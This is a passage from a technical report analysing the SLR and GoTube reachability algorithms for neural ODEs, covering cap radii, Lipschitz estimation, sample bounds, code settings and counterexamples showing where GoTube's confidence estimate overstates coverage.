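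The drawback is that every pass has to solve the variational equation again from time 0 in interval arithmetic. Gruenbacher and colleagues suggest that using one λ for the whole initial ball may be faster. Neubauer's version does this, computing the bound once per time stamp.

But a guaranteed λ for the whole ball also requires the interval computation that limits LRT-NG, which needs a deterministic tube of boxes around every trajectory from the ball. An overestimate enlarges the reachset in LRT-NG, while in SLR it shrinks the caps, so the search needs more samples. Neubauer describes these outcomes as a state explosion and a time explosion, respectively. If the bounds in the interval matrix become infinite, λ is infinite too, every cap has radius zero, and the search never ends.

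The iterative version is partly protected against this. When r is zero, its update rule halves the region, and interval enclosures that start from a smaller region stay finite for longer. It can keep halving until λ is finite, but the resulting caps may be so small that covering the sphere takes far too many of them.

### A gradient without a backward pass

Gradient ascent on the sphere needs the derivative of d with respect to the angles φ. The chain rule splits it into three factors:

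∂d/∂φ = (∂d/∂y) · F · (∂x/∂φ), where y = χ(t, x(φ)).

The right-hand factor is the rate at which the starting state moves as an angle changes. F maps that movement to the resulting movement at time t. The left-hand factor converts the movement at time t into a change in distance from the centre, which in the Euclidean metric is the component of the movement along the line from the central trajectory to y.

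In the linear example, a small increase in the angle of the sample at 45 degrees moves its final state by (−0.1166, 0.0260) per radian. The unit vector from the centre to the final state is (0.976, 0.218). The dot product of these vectors is −0.108, so the distance grows when the angle decreases, and ascent moves the sample towards (0.1, 0).

Both outer factors have explicit formulas, but the paper's formula for ∂x/∂φ is not safe to implement as written. It adds derivatives with respect to different angles, which belong in separate columns of an n × (n − 1) matrix.

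The usual way to differentiate through a neural ODE is the adjoint method of Chen and colleagues. It integrates the state forward to the final time, evaluates the loss there, and then solves a second differential equation backwards to find how the loss depends on the starting state. SLR instead starts from (x, I) and integrates the state and F forward together, so the gradient is available as soon as the solver reaches time t. GoTube's code still does this in *stochastic_reachtube.py*, which appends F to the state and gives both to a single solver.

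Gruenbacher and colleagues say that this halves the optimisation time, because there is no backward pass. That estimate is based on the number of passes, but the passes differ in size. The forward method integrates n + n² equations, or 156 for the 12-dimensional cartpole systems. The adjoint method integrates 12 equations forward and then, if it recomputes the state during the backward pass, 24 backward. So the saving is plausible in low dimensions or when a GPU handles the matrix entries in parallel, but probably does not hold in general.

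### Why the search ends

The convergence proof determines how many random samples are enough in the worst case and does not rely on gradient ascent. Let x\* be a point where d reaches its maximum m\*, let x1 be the first sample, and let λ be a bound for the whole initial ball.

Every visited point has d(x) ≤ m̄, so its cap radius is at least (μ − 1)m̄/λ. During the search m̄ can only rise, and it starts at d(x1) or higher. Every cap therefore has a radius of at least

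r_min = (μ − 1) · d(x1) / λ.

If any sample lands within r_min of x\*, that sample's cap contains x\*. Then m\* = d(x\*) ≤ μ·m̄, so the reported radius is large enough.

Now let p be the fraction of the sphere's area that lies within r_min of x\*. Nobody knows where x\* is, but a sphere looks the same from each of its points, so p depends only on r_min, δ0 and n. One random sample misses this patch with probability 1 − p, and N independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. This shrinks geometrically, and it falls to γ at

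N_max = ln γ / ln(1 − p).

For p, the paper uses a simple lower bound, which replaces the curved patch with a flat disc of slightly smaller radius ρ:

p ≥ (1 / (2√π)) · (Γ(n/2) / Γ((n+1)/2)) · (ρ/δ0)^(n−1), with ρ = r_min · √(1 − (r_min/2δ0)²).

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. On a circle, the factors in front of the last bracket multiply to 1/π.

The independence argument strictly applies only to the samples after the first, because r_min depends on the first sample. Drawing one extra sample fixes this.

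The error probability enters N_max through its logarithm, so high confidence is cheap. Going from γ = 0.05 to γ = 0.001 multiplies the number of samples by only 2.3. The dimension enters through the exponent n − 1, which is much worse. If r_min is a tenth of δ0, each extra dimension multiplies the number of samples by roughly ten. The same exponent applies to λ: in 12 dimensions, an interval bound that is twice too large multiplies N_max by about 2¹¹, or 2,000. (The paper also gives an asymptotic rate with exponent 2n. That is a valid upper limit but much looser than its own explicit formula.)

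The theorem's proof shows that the probability of μ·m̄ ≥ m\* tends to 1. This does not support the stronger conclusion by Gruenbacher and colleagues that the reachset converges, with probability 1, to the smallest ellipsoid around the reachable states. With μ fixed at 1.1, m̄ tends to m\*, so the reported radius tends to 1.1·m\*. Even an ellipsoid with radius exactly m\* is the smallest only among those with the same centre and metric.

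A user also cannot set μ = 1. The paper's theorem allows this value, but r_min is then zero and the proof gives no finite number of samples. Neubauer's restatement of the algorithm requires μ > 1.

### Ninety-three samples on a circle

In the linear example with μ = 1.1, suppose the first sample lies near (0.1, 0), so that d(x1) is about 0.1649. Then

r_min = 0.1 × 0.1649 / 1.649 = 0.01,

a tenth of the initial radius. The points of the circle within 0.01 of the maximiser form an arc of about 0.2 radians, out of 6.28 for the full circle, so p is about 3.2 percent. For γ = 0.05,

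N_max = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0318) ≈ 92.6,

and 93 samples suffice.

A poor first sample weakens the bound. If x1 is near (0, 0.1), d(x1) is only 0.0368, which reduces r_min to 0.0022 and raises N_max to 421. The proof would also work with the distance reached by the first ascent in place of d(x1), which would normally bring N_max back to 93.

The metric SLR itself uses, LRT-NG's A0F⁻¹, also removes the problem here. In this metric, every starting point on the circle ends at distance 0.1 and the stretching factor is 1, so r_min is 0.01 for any first sample.

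The 93-sample bound is conservative. In the Euclidean metric, 28 percent of the circle leads to distances of at least 0.1649/1.1 = 0.1499, and a single sample from that part makes the radius large enough. Ten random samples have a 96 percent chance of including at least one sample from that part. But we would have to know the shape of d beforehand to rely on ten samples, while we can calculate the 93-sample bound from only λ and the first distance.

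The number of samples also depends heavily on μ:

| μ | γ | r_min / δ0 | N_max |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 46 |
| 1.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 93 |
| 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 143 |
| 1.1 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 214 |
| 1.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 940 |

Gruenbacher and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a large μ and checking whether the resulting reachset touches an unsafe region. If it does not, the algorithm can move on to the next time stamp. If it does, the algorithm lowers μ, which shrinks the caps, and continues sampling until the coverage is high enough again. Suppose the unsafe states in the linear example begin at a distance of 0.19. The first search, with μ = 1.2, gives a radius of 0.198 and cannot rule out a collision. With μ = 1.1 the radius is 0.181, so the reachset does not touch the unsafe states. If the unsafe states began at 0.25, the first search would have been enough.

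### Starting again from time 0

At each new time stamp, SLR discards its samples, caps and maximum. It draws new starting states from the original ball and integrates them from time 0. The gradient ascent also moves points on the original sphere, even when t is large.

SLR therefore does not use the reachset at one time stamp to compute the next. If it computes a radius 10 percent too large at time 1, the search at time 2 does not start from the enlarged ball, so the excess cannot compound. A computer can also process all the time stamps in parallel because they are independent.

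These advantages apply to the radius but do not automatically extend to λ. In Neubauer's version, the interval matrix at each time stamp comes from the matrix at the previous one, as in LRT-NG, so its error accumulates and the caps shrink over time.

Restarting also repeats a lot of integration. With 100 equally spaced time stamps, continuing a single trajectory covers 100 intervals, while integrating from 0 to each time stamp separately covers 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050. Each step of gradient ascent also needs another full integration, because moving the starting state changes the whole trajectory. Running the time stamps in parallel reduces the running time but not the total computation.

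### From theory to code

The SLR paper contains proofs and pseudocode but no implementation or experiments. Its introduction nevertheless says that the approach scales to large, real-life neural ODEs, but according to its complexity analysis, the running time grows exponentially with the dimension. The paper identifies this as the main thing to improve.

Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues implemented SLR while developing GoTube and found that it "does not blow up in space, it blows up in time". Even after they dealt with inefficient sampling and vanishing gradients, the algorithm was too slow on the Dubins car, which has only three dimensions, and they could not use it to build tubes for their high-dimensional benchmarks.

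The vanishing gradients may be partly due to the same metric that makes the reachset tight. In the linear example, A0F⁻¹ makes d the same everywhere on the circle, so the gradient is zero at every point. For a nonlinear system, d varies only by what the linear approximation misses. This variation can be very small when the initial ball is small, which leaves little slope for gradient ascent to follow.

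Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues give three reasons for the slowness: the interval computation of λ, gradient ascent that takes more computation than a simple local search, and the propagation of many starting states. They do not report running times for each part, so it is hard to say which matters most. The formula for N_max suggests it is the first, because an inflated λ raises the number of samples by a power of n − 1, and each additional sample requires more gradient ascent and propagation. GoTube gives up the guaranteed λ and uses the samples to estimate how the stretching factor varies.

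## Running GoTube: sampled Lipschitz estimates, caps and the stopping rule

GoTube has the same outline as SLR but drops the two parts that made SLR slow, interval arithmetic and gradient ascent. It computes a stretching factor λ for each sample in ordinary floating-point arithmetic and replaces SLR's guaranteed bound with a statistical estimate, Δλ, of how quickly λ changes from point to point. It makes up for the missing gradient ascent with more random samples, which a GPU can integrate in parallel.

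Without gradient ascent, the starting points never move, so GoTube can save the state and sensitivity matrix at each time stamp and continue from there, instead of restarting from time 0 as SLR does. Gruenbacher and colleagues found that every time stamp after the first takes roughly the same time to compute, so the running time grows linearly with the horizon.

### The loop, line by line

The user supplies the initial ball, a list of time stamps, μ, γ, a batch size b and a distance function. GoTube starts with an empty list V of samples and draws b points uniformly from the surface of the ball. At each time stamp t it does the following:

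1. Set the achieved confidence p̄ to 0.
2. Add the current batch to V and integrate the centre and all samples up to time t. New samples start from time 0, and older ones continue from the previous time stamp.
3. Set m̄ to the largest distance between a sample's state and the centre's state.
4. Compute the stretching factor λ at each sample.
5. Estimate Δλ from the differences between these stretching factors.
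6. Compute a cap radius for each sample.
7. Compute p̄ from the cap radii, the dimension n and δ0.
8. If p̄ is below 1 − γ, draw another batch and go back to step 2. Otherwise, output the ball of radius μ·m̄ around the centre's state.

The printed pseudocode differs from this list in ways that affect a reimplementation. It draws the next batch before checking whether another is needed, and the leftover batch joins V at the next time stamp. A literal implementation would therefore add b points to V at every time stamp, even if the caps already cover enough, and would have to integrate each new point from time 0, so the running time per time stamp would not be constant. The pseudocode also draws the later batches from the whole ball, although the text restricts the search to the surface. The text empties V at each time stamp, which would make it impossible to reuse trajectories.

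### The cap radius

Take a sample x with stretching factor λ, and suppose for now that the stretching factor changes by at most Δλ per unit of distance between starting states. Within distance r of x it is then at most λ + Δλ·r. By the mean value inequality, any starting state y at distance r satisfies

d(y) ≤ d(x) + (λ + Δλ·r)·r.

The cap is safe as long as the right-hand side does not exceed μ·m̄, so the largest safe r solves

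λr + Δλ·r² = μ·m̄ − d(x).

Write g for the slack μ·m̄ − d(x). The positive solution is

r = (−λ + √(λ² + 4Δλ·g)) / (2Δλ).

When Δλ is 0, this formula gives 0/0. Multiplying the top and bottom by λ + √(λ² + 4Δλ·g) removes the problem:

r = 2g / (λ + √(λ² + 4Δλ·g)).

At Δλ = 0 this becomes g/λ, which is SLR's cap radius with the sample's λ in place of the guaranteed bound. The second form is also better to program, because the first subtracts two nearly equal numbers when Δλ is small. When Δλ is very large, r is close to √(g/Δλ) and λ has little effect on it.

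In the linear example, λ is the same everywhere and Δλ is 0. The sample at 45 degrees ended at distance 0.1194 with λ = 1.649, and its slack was 0.0619 once the search had found m̄ = 0.1649 with μ = 1.1. Suppose a nonlinear system had these same values at one sample, but a λ that varied:

| Δλ | Cap radius r | Share of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0375 | 12.0% |
| 5 | 0.0340 | 10.9% |
| 50 | 0.0224 | 7.1% |
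| 500 | 0.0096 | 3.1% |

The caps could be somewhat larger without extra computation. The derivation assumes the worst stretching factor along the whole segment from x to y, but λ only reaches that value at the far end. Integrating the bound along the segment gives λr + ½Δλ·r² instead, under the same assumption. For Δλ = 50, the cap radius would rise from 0.0224 to 0.0267.

### Estimating Δλ from random pairs

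For two starting states a and b, the slope of the stretching factor is

|λa − λb| / ‖a − b‖.

Slopes take little computation, because the program already has λ at every sample. But the largest slope in a sample is normally smaller than the largest slope in the ball, just as m̄ is normally smaller than m\*. In the earlier example dx/dt = x², with starting states from 0.4 to 0.6 and t = 1, λ rises from 2.78 to 6.25. The pair (0.4, 0.6) has a slope of 17.4, while λ changes at a rate of 31.25 at 0.6, and only pairs very close to 0.6 have slopes near that value.

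GoTube therefore estimates how large slopes are distributed, and picks a Δλ far out in the tail:

1. Draw m random pairs, compute their slopes and keep only the largest.
2. Repeat this n times independently, which gives n maxima.
3. Let F̂(x) be the fraction of these maxima that are at most x. This is the empirical distribution function. (The paper's appendix omits the division by n.)
4. Fit a generalised extreme value distribution G to the maxima.
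5. Let D be the largest amount by which G exceeds F̂ at any x.
6. Compute a margin ε for sampling error, and define the lowered curve F_L = G − D − ε.
7. Set Δλ to the value at which F_L reaches √(1 − γ).

The generalised extreme value distribution does for maxima what the normal distribution does for averages. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem considers the maximum of m independent draws, suitably rescaled. If its distribution converges as m grows, the limit belongs to this family:

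G(x) = exp(−(1 + k(x − a)/s)^(−1/k)).

Here a sets the location, s the scale and k the shape. A negative k means the maxima have an upper limit, at a + s/|k|. For example, a fit to yearly maxima in a TU Delft course exercise has shape −0.19 and hence an upper limit. The slopes of a smooth flow on a ball are bounded, so we should expect a negative k. SciPy, a Python library, reports the shape with the opposite sign.

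D, the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, is the largest amount by which the fitted curve exceeds F̂, which is the unsafe direction. Subtracting D from the curve puts it on or below F̂ everywhere.

The margin ε covers the difference between F̂ and the true distribution function F of the maxima. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality states that the chance of F̂ exceeding F by more than ε anywhere is at most e^(−2nε²), whatever F is. Setting this equal to an allowed error γ̂ gives

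ε = √(ln(1/γ̂) / (2n)).

This form requires γ̂ to be at most 0.5. GoTube uses γ̂ = 1 − √(1 − γ), so F_L lies below F everywhere with probability at least √(1 − γ). Lowering a distribution function raises its quantiles, so both subtractions make Δλ larger and the caps smaller.

For example, suppose γ = 0.05, n = 20,000, and the fit has a = 10, s = 2, k = −0.2 and D = 0.005. Then √(1 − γ) is 0.975 and ε is 0.0096. Adding ε and D raises the value G has to reach from 0.975 to 0.989, which increases Δλ from 15.2 to 16.0. The upper limit of the fitted distribution is 20.

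This argument works without the fitted distribution, which never makes Δλ smaller. The curve F̂ − ε is also a lower bound on F, and it is at least as tight as F_L because G − D never exceeds F̂. An implementation could skip steps 4 and 5 and read Δλ directly from the sorted maxima.

### The two theorems and the stopping rule

Gruenbacher and colleagues prove one theorem about caps and one about the reported radius. The cap theorem takes μ > 1, a γ between 0 and 1, and the values of Δλ and r defined above. It states that for points y₁, …, y_m in the cap around a sample,

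Pr(max d(yᵢ) ≤ μ·m̄) ≥ 1 − γ.

A patch with this property is called a Lipschitz cap. Unlike SLR's caps, which hold with certainty, GoTube's hold with a stated probability, because Δλ is a high-probability bound on the slope of a randomly drawn pair, not a bound on every slope in the cap.

The convergence theorem states that for every γ between 0 and 1 there is a number of samples N such that

Pr(μ·m̄ ≥ m\*) ≥ 1 − γ.

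The meaning of m\* depends on the version of the paper. In the preprint, which Gruenbacher and colleagues posted in July 2021 and revised that December, m\* is the maximum over the whole initial ball, while in the published version it is the maximum over a set of m points from the ball. The published statement is weaker, since a finite set may not include the worst starting state.

The proof allows for the caps missing the maximiser, and for the cap that contains it being invalid because Δλ is too small. It puts the probability of avoiding each failure at √(1 − γ) or more, and multiplies the two bounds to get 1 − γ. For the first failure, it reuses SLR's argument from a minimum cap radius.

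In the algorithm, p̄ corresponds to this product:

p̄ = √(1 − γ) · (1 − ∏(1 − p_x)).

The bracket is SLR's coverage estimate, where p_x is a cap's share of the sphere's surface. On a circle, a cap of radius r spans an angle θ = 2·arcsin(r/2δ0) on each side of the sample, so p_x = θ/π. In n dimensions, p_x is the integral of sinⁿ⁻² from 0 to θ, divided by the same integral from 0 to π. The loop ends when the bracket reaches √(1 − γ), which is 97.5 percent for a 95 percent tube and 99.5 percent for a 99 percent tube.

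The linear example shows how this works. Take μ = 1.1 and γ = 0.05, and suppose that a batch of twelve samples happens to land 30 degrees apart, starting at 15 degrees. The largest distance is 0.1595, so μ·m̄ is 0.1755. The samples fall into groups of four with equal distances:

| Angle from the x1 axis | Distance d(x) | Cap radius | Share of the circle per cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 0.1595 | 0.0097 | 3.1% |
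| 45° | 0.1194 | 0.0340 | 10.9% |
| 75° | 0.0555 | 0.0728 | 23.7% |

The bracket comes to 0.811 and p̄ to 0.79, so GoTube draws another batch. If later batches have the same spread of distances, p̄ is 0.94 after the second and 0.97 after the third, and the loop ends with 36 samples. The reported radius of 0.1755 is 6 percent above the true maximum of 0.1649. The radius was already large enough after the first batch, although that batch's caps left both maximisers uncovered. Caps are smallest around the samples with the largest distances, so the area around a maximiser is the hardest to cover.

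### How many pairs the estimate needs

Δλ exists only if n is large enough. A distribution function never exceeds 1, so F_L never exceeds 1 − D − ε. If this limit is below √(1 − γ), F_L never reaches the required level and Δλ does not exist. Even with a perfect fit (D = 0), n must therefore be greater than ln(1/γ̂)/(2γ̂²).

The convergence theorem needs more than this, because its proof applies the cap theorem with γ̂ in place of γ. That leaves a smaller error to share between the sampling margin and the quantile. The minimum numbers of maxima are approximately:

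| Confidence | n for the cap theorem | n for the convergence theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 560 | 2,700 |
| 95% | 2,870 | 13,400 |
| 99% | 105,000 | 475,000 |

Each of these maxima is taken over m pairs of points. Gruenbacher and colleagues report a 99 percent tube for the Dubins car that used 20,000 samples. These form at most 10,000 pairs with no shared points, which is too few for either theorem even with m = 1. So they either drew many additional points for Δλ, used each sample in many pairs, or computed Δλ in some other way. The 20,000 samples form about 200 million pairs if points are reused, but pairs that share a point are not independent, and the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality requires independent maxima.

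Another difference is that the appendix draws the pairs from the initial ball, while the algorithm computes Δλ from V, whose points lie on the ball's surface. The cap argument also relies on stretching factors inside the ball, which slopes measured only on the surface do not cover.

### What the code does

Neubauer wrote GoTube in Python, using JAX, a library that compiles numerical code for GPUs and computes derivatives automatically. In *stochastic_reachtube.py*, JAX's vmap function turns the equations for one trajectory into equations for a whole batch, and pmap divides the batch between GPUs. The central trajectory runs on the CPU, which is faster according to a comment in the code.

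The code solves the ODE with JAX's odeint, an adaptive-step Runge–Kutta method, and sets its absolute and relative tolerances to 10⁻¹⁰. These tolerances control an estimate of the error, whereas the validated integrator in LRT-NG encloses the error. Tolerances this small require double precision, because JAX's default single precision has only about seven significant digits.

The code passes the whole batch to the solver as one large system, so all the trajectories share a step size. JAX's odeint chooses this step size from the root-mean-square error over all the numbers it integrates. A single difficult trajectory in a batch of 10,000 could therefore exceed the tolerance by a factor of up to about 100 without triggering a smaller step. This is probably harmless at a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰, but it would matter to a user who loosens the tolerances to save time.

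The file *dynamics.py* computes the Jacobian by automatic differentiation and sets the metric. The default metric is the identity matrix, which gives the round reachsets of the paper. An ellipsoid option uses F⁻¹, where F is the sensitivity matrix at the centre. This is LRT-NG's optimal metric for a round initial ball. The stretching factors must then use the new metric too, so λ is the norm of F⁻¹F(t, x), which is close to 1 when the initial ball is small.

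Gruenbacher and colleagues explain that a user can handle a time-dependent system by making time an extra state variable whose derivative is 1. The code requires users to make this conversion themselves, because *dynamics.py* rejects systems that depend on time directly. The initial ball then also varies the starting time by up to δ0, so the tube has to cover trajectories that start early or late. The check compares f at times 0 and 1 for a single state, so a system with a forcing term that repeats every second can pass. The results would then be wrong, because the code resets time to 0 at each time step.

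JAX can also speed up methods that do not rely on sampling. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) presents a JAX framework for formal overapproximations of systems with neural dynamics and controllers.

### Choosing the settings

A user defines a system as a Python class with a centre, a radius, a dimension and a function for the right-hand side. In the repository's guide, Gruenbacher and colleagues give the example of a cartpole with a linear controller and a radius of 10⁻⁴. The same radius applies to every state variable, whatever its units, so 10⁻⁴ means a tenth of a millimetre in the cart's position and 10⁻⁴ radians in the pole's angle. If the real uncertainties differ, the user should rescale the variables first.

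The other main choices are options on the command line, except for the solver tolerances, which are parameters of the Python class:

| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| `time_horizon` | Length of the tube in seconds. |
| `time_step` | Spacing of the reachsets. A smaller value gives more of them, but does not make the integration more accurate, because the solver picks its own steps. |
| `batch_size` | Samples per batch. Larger batches run faster per sample but need more memory, and the loop can only stop at the end of a batch. |
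| `gamma` | Error probability at each time stamp. A smaller value requires more coverage and a larger Δλ. |
| `mu` | Ratio of the reported radius to m̄. A larger value gives larger caps and a faster run, but a wider tube. |
| Solver tolerances | Looser values run faster but add errors that γ does not include. |

The paper's pseudocode labels γ the confidence level, but the software uses it as the error probability, so a tube with 95 percent confidence needs `--gamma 0.05`. Entering 0.95 would set the confidence to 5 percent.

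One of the guide's two examples builds a tube for the Van der Pol oscillator, with a reachset every 0.1 seconds for 2 seconds:

`python main.py --benchmark vdp --time_horizon 2 --time_step 0.1 --batch_size 100`

The other computes 50 reachsets for the 12-dimensional cartpole whose neural controller has fixed decay rates:

`python main.py --benchmark cartpoleCTRNN --time_step 0.02 --time_horizon 1 --mu 1.5 --gamma 0.05 --batch_size 10000`

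This command uses μ = 1.5, the default in *stochastic_reachtube.py*, while the paper's comparisons with other tools use 1.1. In 12 dimensions, multiplying a ball's radius by 1.5 multiplies its volume by about 130, compared with about 3 for μ = 1.1. Running the example as written should therefore give a much larger volume than the published one, even with the same samples.

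## Checking the confidence calculation

GoTube stops sampling at a time stamp when p̄ reaches 1 − γ. A 95 percent tube is correctly labelled if at least 95 percent of runs that stop this way report a radius of m\* or more. The worked examples below test this for a single time stamp, using calculations made for this report rather than taken from the SLR or GoTube papers.

If we know the distance d(x) for every starting state, we can work out the success rate exactly. Without local search, the radius μ·m̄ is large enough whenever at least one sample ends at a distance of m\*/μ or more. If a share s of the sphere leads to such distances, N random samples succeed with probability

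1 − (1 − s)^N.

The caps do not appear in this expression. They only affect when the loop stops, and so how large N is.

### Caps are smallest where they matter most

SLR and GoTube estimate the chance that some cap contains the maximiser x\* as 1 − ∏(1 − p_x), where p_x is the area share of the cap around sample x. That cap contains x\* if x lands within r_x of x\*. If all caps had the same radius, as in SLR's convergence proof, the chance of this would be the area share of one cap. But Gruenbacher and colleagues use the area share in the SLR paper's running estimate, where r_x depends on where x landed. Neubauer repeats the formula in 2023.

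The dependence matters because samples near the maximiser get the smallest caps, while the samples with large caps are usually far from it.

In the two-dimensional linear example with μ = 1.1, if the search already has a sample near the maximum, a cap covers 13.8 percent of the circle on average, but the cap around a random sample contains the maximiser (0.1, 0) only 3.4 percent of the time. After about 20 samples, the formula gives 95 percent confidence, but the actual chance that at least one cap contains (0.1, 0) is about 49 percent. The point (−0.1, 0) is also a maximiser, and the chance that the caps contain at least one of the two is about 75 percent.

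The tube is still correct about 99.9 percent of the time, because 20 samples almost always include at least one from the 28 percent of the circle that leads to distances of at least m\*/1.1.

In higher dimensions, the formula can greatly overstate the confidence. Adding ten more contracting coordinates to the example gives one coordinate that grows and eleven that shrink. The stretching factor is still 1.649 everywhere, so Δλ is 0 and GoTube's cap radii are exactly right. But few random points in 12 dimensions lie close to the x1 axis, so only 0.0022 percent of the sphere leads to distances of at least m\*/1.1. The formula gives 95 percent confidence after roughly 3,600 samples, but the radius is then large enough in only about 8 percent of runs.

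Changing the settings does not help much. For a 95 percent tube, GoTube requires this formula to give a confidence of 97.5 percent, which raises the success rate to about 9 percent. A single batch of 10,000 samples, the size in the repository's example for the 12-dimensional cartpole, would succeed 20 percent of the time. Reaching 95 percent would take about 135,000 samples.

In most of the failed runs, the reported radius is only about 5 percent too low. SLR would avoid this error, since gradient ascent from almost any starting point leads to one of the two maximisers. GoTube's LRT-NG metric would also avoid it for this linear system, by making all the distances equal, but the default metric is Euclidean.

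### A hidden peak

The formula can also fail in two dimensions. Suppose the initial ball is the unit disc, and the final distance is 1 on a tenth of the circle and close to 0 on the rest, except for one narrow cone that rises to 1.15 with slope 22. A differential equation can produce this profile if each state moves along its own ray from the centre, at a rate that depends on the direction.

Suppose the algorithm uses a correct Lipschitz constant of 22 and μ = 1.1. Once a sample lands on the plateau, m̄ is 1. Caps on the plateau then have radius 0.1/22 = 0.0045, and caps in the low region have radius 1.1/22 = 0.05, eleven times as large. The low region therefore accounts for nearly all of the reported coverage. The formula reaches 95 percent after about 206 samples, or two or three more if we include the narrow slopes.

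The reported radius is then 1.1, which is too small unless a sample has landed near the tip of the cone, where the distance is at least 1.15/1.1 = 1.045. That part makes up 0.15 percent of the circle, so the chance of success is

1 − (1 − 0.00151)^206 ≈ 27 percent.

Local search would probably find the peak. The whole cone covers 1.7 percent of the circle, and about 97 percent of runs have at least one sample on it. Gradient ascent from such a sample reaches the peak, although SLR skips the ascent if the sample is already inside a cap.

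This error does not affect SLR's fixed bound N_max, because the bound uses the same minimum radius for every cap. In the cone example, the bound is 2,069 samples if the first sample lands on the plateau. That many samples find the tip 95.6 percent of the time, just above the guaranteed 95 percent.

| Example (μ = 1.1) | Samples when the formula reports 95% | Runs with a large enough radius | N_max for 95% |
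|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 2 dimensions | 20 | 99.9% | 93 |
| Linear, 12 dimensions | 3,600 | 8% | 2.6 trillion |
| Hidden cone, 2 dimensions | 206 | 27% | 2,069 |

The last column assumes that the first sample has a distance of m\* in the linear examples and 1 in the cone example. To avoid depending on that one sample, a user could run a pilot batch, compute the minimum cap radius from its largest distance, and draw N_max fresh samples.

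N_max is valid but too large to be practical in 12 dimensions. It must allow for the narrowest peak that the Lipschitz constant permits, but the actual peak in the linear example is much wider. The running estimate stops the search sooner because it counts large caps in places where the distance is low, but those caps give no information about a peak elsewhere.

*A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis* (2021) avoids this error by fixing the distance in advance. Its finite-sample analysis assumes a known Lipschitz constant L and a chosen accuracy ε, and uses the probability that a random input lands within ε/(2L) of a given boundary point. This distance does not depend on the samples, so they can be treated as independent attempts to land in the same region.

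### What the convergence theorem does establish

GoTube's convergence theorem states that for any γ, some number of samples N is enough. The preprint's version can be proved simply without caps. The distance is continuous, so if m\* is positive and μ is above 1, all starting states close enough to the maximiser have distances above m\*/μ. These states make up a positive share of the sphere, so the probability that at least one of N random samples lands among them approaches 1 as N grows.

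But the theorem does not show that the loop has drawn N samples when it stops. In their proof, Gruenbacher and colleagues switch from the varying caps to a minimum cap radius, as in SLR. Their formula for that minimum still contains λ_x, the stretching factor at the individual sample. A minimum that holds for every sample requires the largest stretching factor on the sphere, which is unknown in GoTube. The proof therefore gives users no number they could use in place of the stopping rule.

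In the examples above, the loop terminates, but often with an invalid tube. *TubeDAgger*, a later paper, adopts GoTube's caps and stopping rule and says that the rule ensures termination with a valid bounding tube.

### A quantile is not a maximum

The analysis so far has used correct Lipschitz information, but GoTube has to estimate it. For this it uses Δλ, a high quantile of the slopes of λ between random pairs of starting states.

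The first part of the proof is sound. If the sampled maxima are independent, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a valid lower bound on their distribution function. A new random pair therefore has a slope of at most Δλ with probability at least 1 − γ.

The next step uses the mean value inequality. Between a sample x and another state y, there is a point z whose stretching factor λ_z bounds the change in distance. Gruenbacher and colleagues take λ_x + Δλ·‖x − y‖ as a probabilistic upper bound on λ_z. But z lies wherever the stretching is large along the segment and is not chosen at random, so a statement about random pairs does not cover the pair (x, z). In the convergence proof, they then apply the cap theorem to y = x\*, which is also not random because the function determines it.

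The distances also differ, since random pairs are usually about the ball's radius apart or more, while x and z lie within a single cap. Very few random pairs are that close together, so most of the close pairs can fall outside the quantile.

The equation dx/dt = x² from the earlier examples shows the gap. For starting states drawn uniformly between 0.4 and 0.6, 95 percent of pairs have slopes below about 25. But at 0.6, the starting state that ends farthest from the centre, the stretching factor λ changes at a rate of 31.25. At 0.58, λ is 5.67. With Δλ = 25, the predicted limit at 0.6 is 5.67 + 25 × 0.02 = 6.17, which is below the true value of 6.25.

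GoTube reduces this gap by taking the maximum over m pairs before it computes the quantile. In this example, m = 100 would raise the 97.5 percent quantile to about 30.7, close to the worst case. This works well in one dimension, where pairs near the worst one are fairly common.

Such pairs become rare in higher dimensions. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) bounds the chance that N uniform samples contain no pair whose slope is within a tolerance δ of the true Lipschitz constant. In q dimensions, the bound is 3·exp(−Nκδ^(2q−1)), where κ depends on q. In 12 dimensions the exponent of δ is 23, so halving the tolerance multiplies the number of samples this bound requires by about 8 million.

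*Spatiotemporal Tubes for Temporal Reach-Avoid-Stay Tasks in Unknown Systems* (2024) also fits a distribution to sampled slopes, but uses only pairs at most α apart. According to the paper, its estimates converge to the true constants only as α goes to zero and the numbers of samples go to infinity. Using close pairs would also improve GoTube, though any finite sample would still give an estimate rather than a bound.

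### A flow with two destinations

The gap can be much larger when a flow sends neighbouring states to different places. Take the 12-dimensional system

x1′ = x1 − x1³, with xi′ = −xi for the other eleven coordinates.

The coordinate x1 approaches +1 if it starts positive and −1 if it starts negative. The initial ball has centre (0.09, 0, …, 0) and radius 0.1, so a small part of it lies on the negative side. At t = 10, the centre has moved close to +1, and the true maximum distance from it is about 2.

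The negative side contains 0.0014 percent of the sphere. A run with 20,000 random samples has a 24 percent chance of including a state from it. In most of the other runs, the sample maximum is below 0.001, so the reported radius is more than a thousand times too small.

The sampled stretching factors give little indication of how large the factor can get. About 97 percent of the sphere has a stretching factor of e^(−10), or 0.000045, because the trajectories have converged. In a very thin strip at x1 = 0, the factor is e^10, or about 22,000. Local search would cross the strip from roughly one starting point in a hundred. From the others, it would climb to a lower peak on the positive side.

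This example shows that a random sample can miss both the largest distance and the large stretching factors that would reveal it. It does not establish what confidence GoTube would report, because that depends on how GoTube draws the pairs. Controllers that choose between two actions, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, can plausibly create flows of this kind.

### Which Δλ was used

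The documents also define Δλ differently. In the GoTube paper, it is a quantile. In the summary part of the thesis, Neubauer defines it as the upper end of a Student's t confidence interval for the mean slope. The preprint's theorem uses the quantile, but its pseudocode retains traces of the thesis version, describing Δλ as the "expected local difference quotient".

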